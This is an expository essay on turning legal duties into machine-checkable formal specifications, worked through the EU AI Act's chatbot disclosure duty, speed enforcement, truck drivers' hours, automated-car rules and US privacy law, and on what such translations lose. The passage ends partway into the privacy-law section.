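# Turning Legal Obligations on AI into Machine-Checkable Specifications, and What Is Lost

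## How a legal duty becomes something a machine can check

Laws and contracts state duties in ordinary language. For most of history, only people decided whether someone had kept them, but software now makes some of these decisions. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues, 2025) describes how public authorities use programs to calculate traffic fines and decide who qualifies for a benefit. Companies also run programs over their own records to look for breaches of privacy law. Before a program can do this, someone has to turn the legal text into a specification, which is a statement of required behaviour precise enough for a machine to check whether a record or system satisfies it. The encoder is whoever writes the specification, whether a lawyer, a programmer, a team or a language model.

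Logicians have translated legal duties into machine-checkable form since the 1980s. Duties on artificial intelligence look like good candidates because an AI system is software and can record what it does. One of the shorter duties in European AI law shows how the translation works and where it stops being mechanical.

### The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI

Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, applies to providers, meaning those who develop an AI system, or have one developed, and bring it to the EU market or into service under their own name. The European Commission's *Article 50* page gives the official wording as of 27 July 2026. Providers must design and develop systems that interact directly with people so that those people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system". The duty does not apply where it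 is obvious that the system is an AI to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", given the circumstances and the context of use. It also does not apply to systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime, unless the public can use them to report an offence. Under Article 50(5), people must receive the information clearly and distinguishably, no later than the first interaction.

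The duty in Article 50(1) has applied since 2 August 2026. A package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus gave providers of existing systems until 2 December to start marking AI-generated content under Article 50(2), but the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* makes clear that they got no extra time for Article 50(1). Fines run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) spend about ten pages on Article 50(1) and can help an encoder with the wording. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

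### Choosing what to record

A checking program needs something to check, usually a log. Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024), in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, define a log as a sequence of time-points, each of which pairs a timestamp with the set of events that happened then. An event has a name and some arguments. Two events will do for a first version of Article 50(1):

- Interacts(s, p, c): AI system s sends person p a message in conversation c.
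- Informs(s, p, c): system s tells person p, in conversation c, that it is an AI system.

These two lines already contain a good deal of law. The European Commission splits the scope of the duty into four elements: there must be an AI system, it must be meant to interact, the interaction must be direct, and the other party must be a natural person. A traditional out-of-office reply falls outside the duty because it is not sent by an AI system. If a customer-service worker properly reviews an AI's draft and sends it on, the interaction is no longer direct. Whoever writes the code that logs an Interacts event has to settle all four questions. If the log does not distinguish reviewed drafts from automatic replies, the specification will be wrong regardless of its logic.

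Informs has the same problem, though it looks easier. The Commission does not accept a notice that appears only in the terms and conditions, a vague label such as "assistant", or a bare statement that the system uses large language models. Whoever writes a program to log Informs whenever a banner loads has in effect decided that the banner is clear enough.

Article 50(1) governs how providers design and develop their systems, but a log records only what the systems did. Treating a conversation without a notice as a breach is therefore a sensible but indirect test of the design. A sound design can fail once because of a network fault, and ten thousand conversations with a notice do not prove that the design will work in the next one.

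### Writing the obligation

The sentence "if a system interacts with a person, it informs the person" describes a world in which nobody breaks the law. To express a duty, which can be broken, people who encode laws use deontic logic, the logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. Its basic operator is O, and O φ means "it is obligatory that φ". On the standard account, O φ is true when φ holds in every ideal alternative to the actual situation, meaning every alternative in which everyone does what the law requires. O φ can therefore be true while φ is false, in which case the duty has been breached.

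Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, searched the Act for the words that correspond to these operators. "Shall" normally introduces an obligation, "shall not" a prohibition, and "may" or "is empowered to" a permission. Lawniczak notes that "shall" sometimes has other uses in legal texts. The second sentence of Article 50(1) begins "This obligation shall not apply", which removes a duty rather than prohibiting an action. An encoder who replaced every "shall not" with a prohibition operator would get that sentence wrong.

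Obligations in the Act also belong to particular parties, so a fuller notation attaches the bearer's name to the operator. Here the bearer is always the provider, and plain O will do:

Interacts(s, p, c) → O Informs(s, p, c)

The arrow means "if … then". What the line lacks is any notion of when the notice has to come.

### Adding the time

Temporal logic has operators that express when something holds. Hublet and colleagues use a version called Metric First-Order Temporal Logic. "Metric" means that an encoder can attach a time limit to an operator, and "first-order" means that formulas can refer to every system or every person. The table lists the logic's four basic temporal operators, with their usual symbols, below the three deontic ones. The sign ¬ means "not".

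| Symbol | In words | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| O φ | it is obligatory that φ | φ holds in every ideal alternative |
| F φ | it is forbidden that φ | the same as O ¬φ |
| P φ | it is permitted that φ | the same as ¬O ¬φ |
| □ φ | ALWAYS φ | φ holds now and at every later time-point |
| ◇ φ | EVENTUALLY φ | φ holds now or at some later time-point |
| ■ φ | HISTORICALLY φ | φ holds now and at every earlier time-point |
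| ◆ φ | ONCE φ | φ holds now or at some earlier time-point |

Article 50(5) calls for ONCE. Whenever the system sends a message, a notice must already have appeared or must appear at that same moment:

Interacts(s, p, c) → O ◆ Informs(s, p, c)

The operator covers the present as well as the past, which suits a deadline of "at the latest at the time of the first interaction". EVENTUALLY would be a mistake, because it would let a provider wait until the end of the conversation to make the disclosure.

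EVENTUALLY does fit a related requirement. The Commission says that providers must also ensure disclosure when someone asks the system about its nature. In symbols, a question from p leads to ◇ Informs. Without a time limit, this formula is nearly useless for monitoring, because the system could still answer after any period of silence, so a monitor can never establish a breach from a finite log. The encoder has to add a limit, such as one minute, because the Commission's text doesn't give one.

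Including c in Informs(s, p, c) is another choice by the encoder. It ties the notice to the conversation, so a person who uses the same chatbot every week must get a new notice each time. It is unclear whether the law requires this. The Commission says in one passage that a single prominent notice before the first interaction with a particular person will suffice in most cases, and in another that the information should come at least once at the start of an interactive session. The two have the same effect for someone who uses the chatbot once but may differ for the weekly user, and the encoder chooses between them by keeping or deleting c.

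### Adding the exception

What remains is "unless this is obvious". In classical logic a conclusion, once drawn, survives any further information. Legal exceptions don't behave like that: a lawyer who concludes that a provider must give notice will withdraw the conclusion on learning that the AI's nature was obvious. Lawniczak therefore matches the Act's exceptions with non-monotonic logic, in which new facts can cancel old conclusions. The usual building block is a defeasible rule, whose conclusion holds unless an exception or a stronger rule applies. With a double arrow for "normally, if … then", Article 50(1) becomes a pair of rules and a ranking:

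Rule 1: Interacts(s, p, c) ⇒ O ◆ Informs(s, p, c)

Rule 2: Obvious(s, c) ⇒ ¬O ◆ Informs(s, p, c)

Rule 2 overrides Rule 1.

Obvious takes the system and the conversation as arguments, but not the person p, because the Act's test is based on a hypothetical reasonable person, not the individual at the keyboard. The exception therefore doesn't depend on whether a particular customer was fooled by the chatbot or recognized it as one.

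Interacts and Informs stand for events that software can record, at least roughly. Obvious is an uninterpreted predicate, a term that appears in the formula but stands for no event, and a human must decide whether it is true. The logic specifies what follows in either case, but it doesn't help determine whether the interaction was obvious.

A monitor, which detects violations in a record of events, looks for time-points at which the duty exists and its content is false. For that purpose the rules boil down to one condition on the log, where ∀ means "for every" and ∧ means "and":

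□ ∀s ∀p ∀c [ (Interacts(s, p, c) ∧ ¬Obvious(s, c)) → ◆ Informs(s, p, c) ]

In English, whenever any system sends any person a message in any conversation and it is not obvious that the system is an AI, the system has by that moment told the person that it is one.

### Three conversations

Suppose a monitor receives the following invented log. A human reviewer fills in the last column.

| Time | Conversation | Events | Obvious? |
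|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | 1: a bank's voice assistant and a caller | Informs, Interacts | (blank) |
| 10:00 | 2: a shop's helpdesk chatbot, with a human name and photograph, and a customer | Interacts | No |
| 10:03 | 2: the same | Informs, Interacts | No |
| 11:00 | 3: an assistant in a firm's internal IT-support channel and a new employee | Interacts | (blank) |

Conversation 1 complies. The assistant introduces itself as an AI in its first message, so ◆ Informs becomes true at 09:00 and stays true for the rest of the call. Once the right-hand side of the condition is true, the left-hand side no longer affects the result, so the monitor does not need the reviewer's answer.

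Conversation 2 is in breach. At 10:00 the chatbot has sent a message, the reviewer has found that its nature was not obvious, and no notice has appeared by then. The notice at 10:03 covers the later messages, but □ requires the condition to hold at every time-point, and it fails at 10:00. (The conversation would have passed with ◇ in place of ◆.) The check still relied on the reviewer to judge obviousness and type "No". That judgement was easy here, because the Commission's examples of interactions that are not obvious include helpdesk chatbots whose replies users may take for human, and it mentions a human profile picture as a relevant factor.

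In conversation 3 the assistant gave no notice and the reviewer has given no answer. With these values from the log, the condition reduces to a single term, Obvious. The provider complied if it was obvious that the assistant was an AI, and is otherwise in breach. The Commission's examples come close to this case without settling it. They accept as obvious an internal assistant for properly trained staff who know that they are using AI. Here, human technicians also answer in the channel, and the employee arrived on Monday. The test concerns the average member of the audience rather than this new employee, which helps the provider, but the mixed channel does not help.

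Many programs would still return a verdict on conversation 3. In a typical defeasible system, Rule 2 applies only when someone has established its condition, so if that cell is blank, Rule 1 still applies and the program reports a breach. One legal argument for this default is that the Commission expects providers to "assess and demonstrate" that the interaction was obvious, and wants the exception read restrictively. But a blank cell may only mean that nobody has checked yet. Treating "unknown" as "no" is a decision about the burden of proof that readers would not see in the program's output.

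### Rules, standards and open texture

The encoder could try to do without the reviewer by defining "obvious" in terms of simpler facts drawn from the Guidelines. Under the Guidelines, the provider first identifies the audience likely to encounter the system, then asks how well-informed, observant and circumspect an average member of it would be. Visible mechanical parts make it more obvious that a robot is a machine, while a natural-sounding voice makes it less obvious that a caller is an AI. If the general public, including vulnerable people, can access the system and it is less obvious to them that they are interacting with AI, the provider cannot rely on the exception. For example, the exception covers code-review chatbots open only to professional developers but not a robotic pet that closely resembles the real animal.

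Some of this would be quite easy to program. For example, a provider can record whether access is open only to professional developers. But other parts replace one judgement with several, such as when staff are "properly trained" and how similar "highly similar" is. For vague wording in the Act, Lawniczak suggests fuzzy logic, which gives a statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Applied to "obvious", this would require a person to supply two numbers, one for how obvious the interaction was and one for how obvious is enough. The Commission's threshold is that "almost no doubt" should remain, but the Commission gives no figure for it.

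Whether a machine can check a duty depends partly on whether the duty is a rule or a standard. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule. The lawmaker has decided in advance which fact matters and what the limit is, so a calibrated sensor can do most of the checking. A duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. The lawmaker names what matters, and someone decides later what it required in a particular case, such as on a wet road outside a school at four in the afternoon. Rules are easier to predict and check, but they can allow dangerous driving, such as 48 km/h in thick fog, and prohibit driving that may be safe, such as 55 km/h on an empty road at dawn. Article 50 contains both kinds of norm. Its deadline is close to a rule and was expressed in the formula with one operator, while "obvious" is a standard and could not be expressed in the formula.

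Lawmakers cannot solve the problem just by writing more rules, because of what legal theorists call open texture. A term has open texture when it is unsettled how it applies to some unforeseen cases, however clear it is in familiar ones. This differs from ordinary vagueness, where people agree on the scale but dispute the cut-off, such as how loud a sound must be to count as "loud". Consider a phone call in which a human agent does the talking but an AI system rewrites each sentence and speaks it in a synthetic voice. One can argue from the Guidelines either that the caller is interacting directly with an AI system or that the caller is interacting with a person who uses a tool. If a formula contains Interacts(s, p, c), whoever writes the logging code has to decide which it is. Guintchev and colleagues report that scholars of law and technology widely regard open texture as the main obstacle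 to writing law in formal languages, though philosophers dispute how deep it goes. They also warn that definitions may not solve the problem, since programmers have trouble even with seemingly clear terms that EU road transport law defines, such as "driving time".

### Correct by the formula, or correct by the law

The monitor can establish with certainty that the log of conversation 2 breaks the formula, but not that the formula correctly expresses Article 50(1). If the encoder had written ◇ instead of ◆, the monitor would have reported with equal certainty that conversation 2 satisfied the formula.

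Machines are good at checking whether a system meets its specification. A separate check is whether the specification is faithful, meaning that it expresses an acceptable reading of the law. Hublet and colleagues separate the two in their list of requirements for a usable legal specification. A software tool can test whether a formula is enforceable, roughly whether a program could make a system comply with it, but they assign the check for faithfulness to a legal expert, with technical help on whether each logged event matches the legal concept it is named after.

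Legal experts can also miss errors in these formulas. Hublet and colleagues re-examined a formula from an earlier project, DAPRECO, that legal experts had already reviewed. It represented Article 7(1) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which requires an organisation that relies on a person's consent to be able to demonstrate that the person gave it. The formula imposed this duty only when consent and data processing happened at the same time-point. If someone agreed on Monday and the organisation used their data on Tuesday, the duty did not apply. Adding a single ONCE operator fixed the error. Hublet and colleagues think the reviewers missed it partly because nobody had documented what the formula's terms meant, and partly because the formula represented time in too complicated a way. Their own study was preliminary and involved no legal experts, so it is better evidence that such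 errors survive review than that their method would catch them all.

### Four kinds of loss

A translation can lose part of the law in four ways, and the small formula for Article 50(1) manages all of them.

The encoder may omit a provision. For example, the formula leaves out the exception for law enforcement and the periodic reminders that the Commission thinks will probably be necessary for AI companions and other riskier uses. Such omissions are easy to find, because anyone can compare the text with the formula clause by clause.

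A term may be left for a human to judge, as "obvious" is. The formula keeps a place for the term, so its meaning is not lost, but the check is no longer fully automated. A claim that a machine checks compliance with Article 50(1) needs that qualification.

The encoder may choose one reading where the law allows several. Requiring a notice in every conversation was such a choice, and treating a blank as "not obvious" would be another. These choices are harder to spot than omissions because the finished formula looks complete and doesn't show the rejected reading.

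Finally, a system may pass the check without serving the duty's purpose. According to the Commission, the duty exists so that people can make informed decisions about what a system produces, avoid relying on it too much and adjust their trust. The formula tests only whether a notice appeared. The Commission worries about "banner blindness", where people stop noticing notices because they are everywhere. A provider could show a notice at the start of every conversation, pass the check each time, and still have customers who hang up convinced that they spoke to a person. This is formal compliance, which means satisfying the specification or test whether or not the purpose of the law is served. The log would not show that these customers were mistaken, because neither of the two events records what anyone believed.

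## Driving law: speed limits, truck drivers' hours and automated cars

A speed limit seems like the easiest duty to automate because it is a rule rather than a standard, contains no term like "obvious", and depends on a number that a sensor can measure. In 2013 Lisa Shay, John Nelson and Gregory Conti of the US military academy at West Point and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog tested whether it is that easy by having 52 programmers automate the enforcement of speed limits from the same driving data.

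### Fifty-two programs for one commute

The speeds came from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius, and a second dataset contained the speed limits. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students who had two weeks to write software that found violations and issued mock tickets. They did not collaborate. The Practical Ethics blog post *Strict-ish liability?* reports that, for the same hour-long drive, the programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

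Deciding what counts as one offence was the hard part, since comparing a speed with a limit is trivial. If a car in a 50 mph zone sends one reading per second, and the readings are 49, 52, 53, 50, 51, 62, 63 and 49, four programmers could reasonably count the offences in four different ways.

| What the program treats as one offence | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Each reading above 50 | 5 |
| Each unbroken run of readings above 50 | 2 |
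| Each unbroken run of readings above 61 | 1 |
| Each unbroken run above 50 that lasts at least ten seconds | 0 |

This question arises when a sensor follows a car continuously. An officer with a speed gun rarely faces it, because the officer takes a reading, stops the car and writes a ticket. Shay and colleagues also asked whether the time spent above the limit should affect how serious the offence is, and the programmers had to decide that themselves too.

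The 61 mph threshold in the table comes from a real road in Washington, DC. *Data Enforced* (2021) explains that the city's speed cameras issue a citation only when a vehicle exceeds the limit by more than 11 mph, so on this road, where the limit is 50, drivers are not cited at 61 or below. A year after enforcement began there, 99% of drivers were at or below 61 and the average speed was 50. Drivers had clearly slowed down, but an average of 50 means that some were still breaking the posted limit. The limit enforced against those drivers was 61, which was set by whoever chose the 11 mph margin.

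Human officers also apply a tolerance, usually of 5 to 10 mph according to Ars Technica. Some of the students who had to implement "the letter of the law" found that their programs issued far more tickets than an officer would. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), a report on Hartzog and Conti's talk about the results, attributes part of the variation between programs to the choice between following the letter of the law by ticketing every violation and following its intent by tolerating some minor ones. Other students received a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed. Shay and colleagues, who later published the experiment as a chapter of *Robot Law*, found that this specification reduced the differences between programs but did not eliminate them.

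The students had no legal training, and a police authority would presumably test its software before fining anyone, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real enforcement systems go wrong. But it shows how many decisions remain after the lawmaker has set the speed limit. The students did not trust their own programs. When the researchers asked whether they would want to drive on roads policed by them, all said no except one, who would agree if she could build in a secret exemption for herself.

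A program that tickets every reading above the limit is open to two objections. The first is that nobody can comply with it. On hilly stretches the Prius exceeded the limit even with its cruise control set exactly to the limit, though a tolerance would fix that. The second is that lawmakers never meant anyone to enforce the limit so completely. In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue that legislatures wrote many laws on the assumption that officers would catch few offenders and let some of those go. They propose a principle of conservation, under which an authority that automates one stage of enforcement, such as detection, should keep or add human judgement at another, such as the decision to punish.

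Discretion also lets in prejudice, which weakens this argument. At the conference, audience members asked whether a system with human error, bias and corruption is really better than one that leaves no room for judgement. A tolerance written into code at least applies to every driver equally, and people can debate it in public if the authority publishes it. But an officer can make an exception for a driver who was rushing someone to hospital, and a fixed tolerance can't.

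### Do trained encoders agree?

Like the students, three legally trained research assistants in Australia encoded the same law differently. In an experiment in late 2020, they encoded parts of their country's Copyright Act in a programming language that combines defeasible rules with deontic operators. In the first week, each encoded the same four sections alone. A program then measured the agreement between each pair by dividing the number of items they shared by the average number each had written. On average, they shared 4.27% of their basic terms and none of their rules.

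Before the second week, the coders met for two hours to agree on key terms, then separately encoded three other sections. The overlap in terms rose to 57.64%, but the overlap in rules rose only to 1.01%.

These figures overstate the disagreement because the program compared strings of text, and an encoder can write "if A or B, then C" as one rule or as two with the same legal effect. After the researchers tidied up names, tenses and structure, the overlap in rules was 16.85% for the first week and 38.72% for the second. The study had three participants and used different sections each week, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the meeting.

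But some of the remaining differences were legal. The Act exempts fair dealing "for the purpose of research or study". One encoder treated this as a single term, while another separated research from study, as an Australian court had done. The same section lists matters to which a decision-maker "shall" have regard. One of the three encoders wrote these as plain facts, with no obligation attached, and the code would run without error either way.

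Adding a lawyer to the team does not reliably solve the problem either. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, gave part of the US bankruptcy code to fifteen teams and asked each to build a tool that tells users how the law applies to them. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. Even the mixed teams produced tools that mostly gave incorrect advice and made the law look stricter than it is, and the participants did not notice the errors. The sessions were short and the lawyers were students, so experienced teams with more time may do better. But Escher and colleagues note that many real projects also have tight deadlines and staff without training in both fields.

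### A truck driver's week

In the European Union, software already does much of the checking of truck and bus drivers' hours. Regulation 561/2006 limits how long they may drive and sets when they must rest. A tachograph in the vehicle records whether the driver is driving, resting or doing other work, and programs check the recording for violations. Although the law consists almost entirely of numbers and dates, Jespersen, de Almeida Borges and colleagues found in *When logic lays down the law* (2018) that programmers have to settle several points the legislators left open. They worked from the wording in force in 2018, which is also used here.

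Some of the problems are only a matter of drafting. Under Article 6(1), daily driving time "shall not exceed nine hours", but a driver may extend it to ten hours twice a week. Translating these sentences separately produces a contradiction, because the first forbids driving more than nine hours on any day and the second sometimes allows it. An encoder could use a defeasible rule with an exception, as for Article 50 of the AI Act. Jespersen and colleagues prefer to rewrite the rule without an exception, so that daily driving time must never exceed ten hours and may exceed nine hours at most twice a week. Both solutions give the same verdicts.

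Another provision makes no sense if read literally. Under it, a driver "shall have taken" a new daily rest within 24 hours of the end of the last daily or weekly rest, which suggests that the new rest must be over by then. But a weekly rest normally lasts more than 24 hours, so no driver could extend a daily rest into a weekly one, as the Regulation allows and in effect requires. Jespersen and colleagues conclude that the new rest need only have begun by then. The equally official Portuguese version avoids the difficulty by requiring drivers to take a new rest within each 24-hour period, so a programmer working from it might never notice that the provision needs interpreting.

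The word "week" causes a deeper problem. The Regulation defines it as the time from 00:00 on Monday to 24:00 on Sunday. In ordinary usage, a week can also be any seven-day period, and "weekly" means roughly "once every seven days". Jespersen and colleagues argue that the Regulation needs both senses but defines only one. For example, an event that runs from 23:30 every Sunday to 00:30 on Monday happens once every seven days, but no single occurrence falls entirely within a week as defined.

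Weekly rests often cross midnight on Sunday, so the law allows a weekly rest that falls in two weeks to count towards either week, but not both. The program has to assign the rest to one of them. Jespersen and colleagues describe a driver with five weekly rests in six weeks. A 48-hour rest straddles weeks 2 and 3, and a 72-hour rest straddles weeks 3 and 4. A program that works forwards counts the 48 hours towards week 2 and the 72 hours towards week 3. That leaves nothing for week 4, so the driver is fined for failing to rest in the week in which they rested most. A program that works backwards would leave week 2 without a rest instead. There is a violation either way, because three weeks share two rests, but the week for which the driver is fined depends on the order in which the program processes the weeks.

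The allocation rule can also postpone a violation. Suppose a driver starts the weekly rest of week 1 only at midday on Sunday and rests until the following Saturday. The rest counts towards week 1, which leaves week 2 without a weekly rest. If the driver begins another long rest on the Sunday of week 2, that rest counts towards week 2, and week 3 is left without one instead. The driver can continue like this for more than a year, by which time the company may lawfully have deleted the records of the first week. When the pattern stops, an inspector who sees only the remaining records may find nothing wrong.

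### One record, two verdicts

A regular weekly rest lasts at least 45 hours. In any two consecutive weeks, a driver may replace one of the two regular rests with a reduced one of at least 24 hours, but must make up the missing hours in one block "before the end of the third week following the week in question". That wording sets a deadline for the extra rest but no earliest date.

Take a driver with the following invented record, which is in order in every other respect.

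| Week | Weekly rest | Compared with 45 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 hours | 21 more |
| 2 | 24 hours | 21 fewer |
| 3 | 45 hours | equal |
| 4 | 45 hours | equal |
| 5 | 45 hours | equal |

The driver rested 24 hours in week 2, 21 fewer than the regular 45, and has to make up the difference by the end of week 5. On a literal reading the driver has complied, because the 66-hour rest in week 1 contains 21 extra hours in one block and took place before the end of week 5. On a purposive reading, compensation has to come after the reduction it makes up for. Weeks 3, 4 and 5 contain no extra rest, so the driver is in breach when week 5 ends.

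With the operators used for Article 50, the purposive reading requires EVENTUALLY with a limit of three weeks. The literal reading also accepts ONCE, with no limit on how far back the program may look. Jespersen and colleagues point out that extra rest from three years earlier would then count. They consider the best case for the literal reading, a driver who knows that next week will be busy and rests more in advance. They answer that people cannot store up sleep, so resting in advance does not serve the Regulation's aim of keeping tired drivers off the road. The purposive reading therefore fits that aim, but a driver facing a fine has a good reason to insist on the literal reading, because it fits the words.

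Compensation can also make it impossible to say which week was illegal. Suppose a driver takes weekly rests of 44, 45, 45, 45, 24 and 45 hours. The driver owes one hour from week 1. Taking that hour out of a later 45-hour rest leaves only 44 hours there, so that rest becomes a reduced one and must be compensated in turn. The missing hour can be shifted from rest to rest in this way until it reaches the 24-hour rest, which may not be next to another reduced rest. The six weeks together are illegal, but if either the first or the last is removed, the remaining five can still be legal, depending on what the driver does next. Jespersen and colleagues show that the two weeks responsible can be arbitrarily far apart.

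They conclude that programmers, not legislators, are deciding what is legal, and they suggest that lawmakers write such laws with mathematical precision. Their most radical proposal is to make the algorithm the official law. They were working on a project funded by a company that develops legal software for road transport, so they are not neutral about the remedy, but anyone can check their examples against the articles.

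### Checking a recording against a formula

Once an encoder has chosen a reading of the law, a program still has to apply it to a very long record. Müller and Joosten (2023), in *Model-checking in the Foundations of Algorithmic Law*, use model-checking, a method engineers use to verify hardware and software. They treat a tachograph recording as a string of letters, one per minute, with d for driving, r for resting and w for other work. The string dddwrr stands for three minutes of driving, one of other work and two of rest. A two-month recording has 87,840 letters. They write the law as a formula, and a program called a model-checker decides whether the string satisfies it.

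The attraction is that one model-checker can serve many laws. When the legislature amends the Regulation, the encoder changes the formula and leaves the program alone. The same set-up can also answer other questions. One is whether it is possible to comply with a law at all, which amounts to asking whether any string satisfies the formula. Another is how a driver can schedule the 10,080 minutes of next week so as to drive as long as possible without breaking the law. (A company that uses the program like this has turned a set of safety limits into a target.)

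It is hard to find a suitable language for the formulas. Article 6(2) limits weekly driving time to 56 hours, or 3,360 minutes. Basic temporal logic can express "always" and "eventually" but cannot add up minutes, so the straightforward translation lists every arrangement of driving and non-driving minutes that stays within the limit. Müller and Joosten calculate that this one-line rule would take more than 10^2784 alternatives. Metric temporal logic can put time limits on its operators, but these restrict when something happens rather than how long it lasts in total. Monadic second-order logic, a much richer language, can express the Regulation quite naturally, but the standard method of checking its formulas can become too slow to be practical as they get longer.

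Müller and Joosten propose stopwatch automata instead. An automaton is an abstract machine that reads a string letter by letter and moves between a fixed number of states. Theirs also has stopwatches, which it can start, pause and reset. The 56-hour rule needs only one stopwatch, which runs during every d, pauses during every r and w, and resets to zero at midnight on Sunday. If it passes 3,360 minutes, the automaton rejects the recording. They built such an automaton for Regulation 561 and found that the computation needed for checking remains manageable.

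None of this resolves the case of the driver who rested for 66 hours in week 1. An encoder can write one automaton for the literal reading and another for the purposive one, and the model-checker will correctly accept the record under one and reject it under the other. Müller and Joosten acknowledge that encoders often have to resolve ambiguities or even repair the law, and they want experts from different fields to do this together. They also require the formalized law to remain readable to people, which counts against replacing the text with an algorithm.

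The Regulation prescribes coordinated universal time (UTC), but Müller and Joosten write that no tachograph is known to record in it, and that converting the data can in theory change the results drastically. Researchers also differ on the unit of time. Müller and Joosten use minutes, which they read the Regulation as requiring, while Jespersen and colleagues found no smallest unit in it and used seconds, based on a later technical regulation.

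### Cars that have to obey while moving

Tachograph software checks a trip after it ends, but an automated car has to obey the law while it drives, so its specification is used for runtime enforcement as well as monitoring. *Legal Decision-making for Highway Automated Driving* (2023) describes a module that compares a car's planned speed with the legal limits and replaces it if it falls outside them. The researchers tested the module on recorded motorway traffic. One recorded vehicle had been speeding, and with the module it came within the limit after one second. Another started too fast, then drove legally and finally became too slow. The module lowered its speed at the start, left the planned speed unchanged while it was legal, and later held the car at the minimum legal speed.

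Even with the module, each car was briefly in violation at the start, because no car can slow down instantly. A program from the West Point experiment that issues a ticket for every reading that shows a violation would have ticketed each car.

Keeping a safe distance is a harder rule to express. German law requires drivers, as a rule, to leave enough space to stop behind the vehicle in front even if it brakes suddenly. Maierhofer, Althoff and colleagues included this duty when they put German motorway rules into metric temporal logic in 2020. The encoder can derive the necessary gap from school physics. Suppose that the car behind is travelling at speed v, reacts after t seconds and then brakes at rate b. Before it stops it covers vt + v²/2b. The vehicle in front, with speed u and braking rate c, covers u²/2c. The gap has to make up the difference:

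safe gap = vt + v²/2b − u²/2c

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) behind a vehicle travelling at 25 (90 km/h). Both can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and the automated car reacts in half a second. The safe gap is 15 + 56.25 − 39.06, or about 32 metres, so a car that keeps 40 metres away complies. If poorer tyres mean the automated car can brake at only 6 metres per second squared, its braking distance rises from 56.25 to 75 metres and the safe gap to about 51, so a 40-metre gap is a violation.

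The statute contains no figures for reaction time or braking, so the encoder has to supply them. Engineers can measure both for a given car. When both vehicles travel at the same speed with the same brakes, the formula reduces to vt, speed multiplied by reaction time. At 108 km/h that is 15 metres for a computer that reacts in half a second and 30 metres for a person who needs one second. An encoder who uses the computer's reaction time therefore allows it to drive much closer than a person safely could, which may make the driver in front uncomfortable.

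The gap then goes into a temporal formula. In simplified form, with o for another vehicle:

□ ∀o [ (InFront(o) ∧ SameLane(o) ∧ ¬RecentCutIn(o)) → SafeGap(o) ]

The formula includes RecentCutIn because another driver may move into the gap and make it too small through no fault of the automated car. It allows the car a few seconds to restore the distance. Metric temporal logic expresses this with a time-limited ONCE operator, so the exemption holds if the other vehicle cut in within the last few seconds. "As a rule" in the German text leaves room for exceptions, and the encoder has picked one of them and given it a duration.

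German law also forbids the driver in front to brake hard "without compelling reason". The formula for Article 50 left the word "obvious" for a human to judge, but an automated car has to apply the braking rule without human judgment, so Maierhofer and colleagues replaced the phrase with things that a car can measure. In outline, braking counts as "hard" above a threshold for deceleration, and it is allowed only if the vehicle ahead is too close or is braking so sharply that the car has to respond. These reasons cover most hard braking in ordinary motorway traffic, but not braking for a deer or a fallen ladder on an otherwise empty road. A car that brakes hard for a deer there would violate the formula, though a court would accept the reason.

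The encoder can add deer, ladders and ambulances to the list. Formalizing the rules for intersections, as Maierhofer and colleagues did in 2022, requires similar decisions. Under German law, a driver who has to give way may proceed only if this will neither endanger nor substantially impede those with priority. To check that, a program needs a figure for how much another driver can be made to slow down before the impediment counts as substantial.

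Henry Prakken, who studies AI and law, argued in 2017 that such lists will always be incomplete. Working from Dutch traffic law, Prakken pointed to exceptions, conflicts between rules, vague terms and the common sense needed to apply the rules. A driver will cross a solid line to get round a broken-down van if the road is clear. To do the same, an automated car must recognize that the van isn't just waiting at a light, that the line is there to prevent collisions and that nobody is coming. A defeasible rule can state that the exception outranks the prohibition, but it can't help the car recognize when the exception applies.

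A car may not need to handle every exception to drive legally, since it can stop and wait or ask a remote operator when its software cannot resolve a case. This is a reasonable default on a quiet street, but a car that waits in every such case will sometimes obstruct traffic, which may also be illegal. Waiting is even less practical on a motorway. A person reviewing a chatbot log can leave a difficult entry blank and return to it later, but a car at 108 km/h travels 60 metres if its software takes two seconds to compute whether the reason for braking is compelling.

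## US health and bank privacy law in temporal logic

An auditor can decide a month later whether a hospital had a good reason to send someone a patient's file, whereas an automated car has to judge its reason for braking within a fraction of a second. The Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) governs such disclosures of patient information, and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA) governs what banks and other financial institutions disclose about their customers. *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010) describes a translation into logic of the parts of both laws that regulate the transmission of information. With the legal text and explanations, the translation runs to about 120 pages. It is based on GLBA as of 1999 and the Privacy Rule as of 2002, so details of the current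 law may differ.

### Privacy as rules about who tells whom what

DeYoung and colleagues built on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information. They did so because HIPAA does not fit well with the popular theory that privacy is a person's control over their own information. Under HIPAA, a hospital may disclose a patient's records for treatment without the patient's consent, and patients lose the right to see their own records if access would endanger them or someone else.

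Whether it is appropriate to share information depends on the setting, such as healthcare or education. Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* describes a privacy norm by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes. When a patient tells a doctor about a symptom in confidence, the patient is both sender and subject, and confidentiality is the transmission principle. If the doctor then passes the same information to the patient's employer, that breaks a norm of healthcare.

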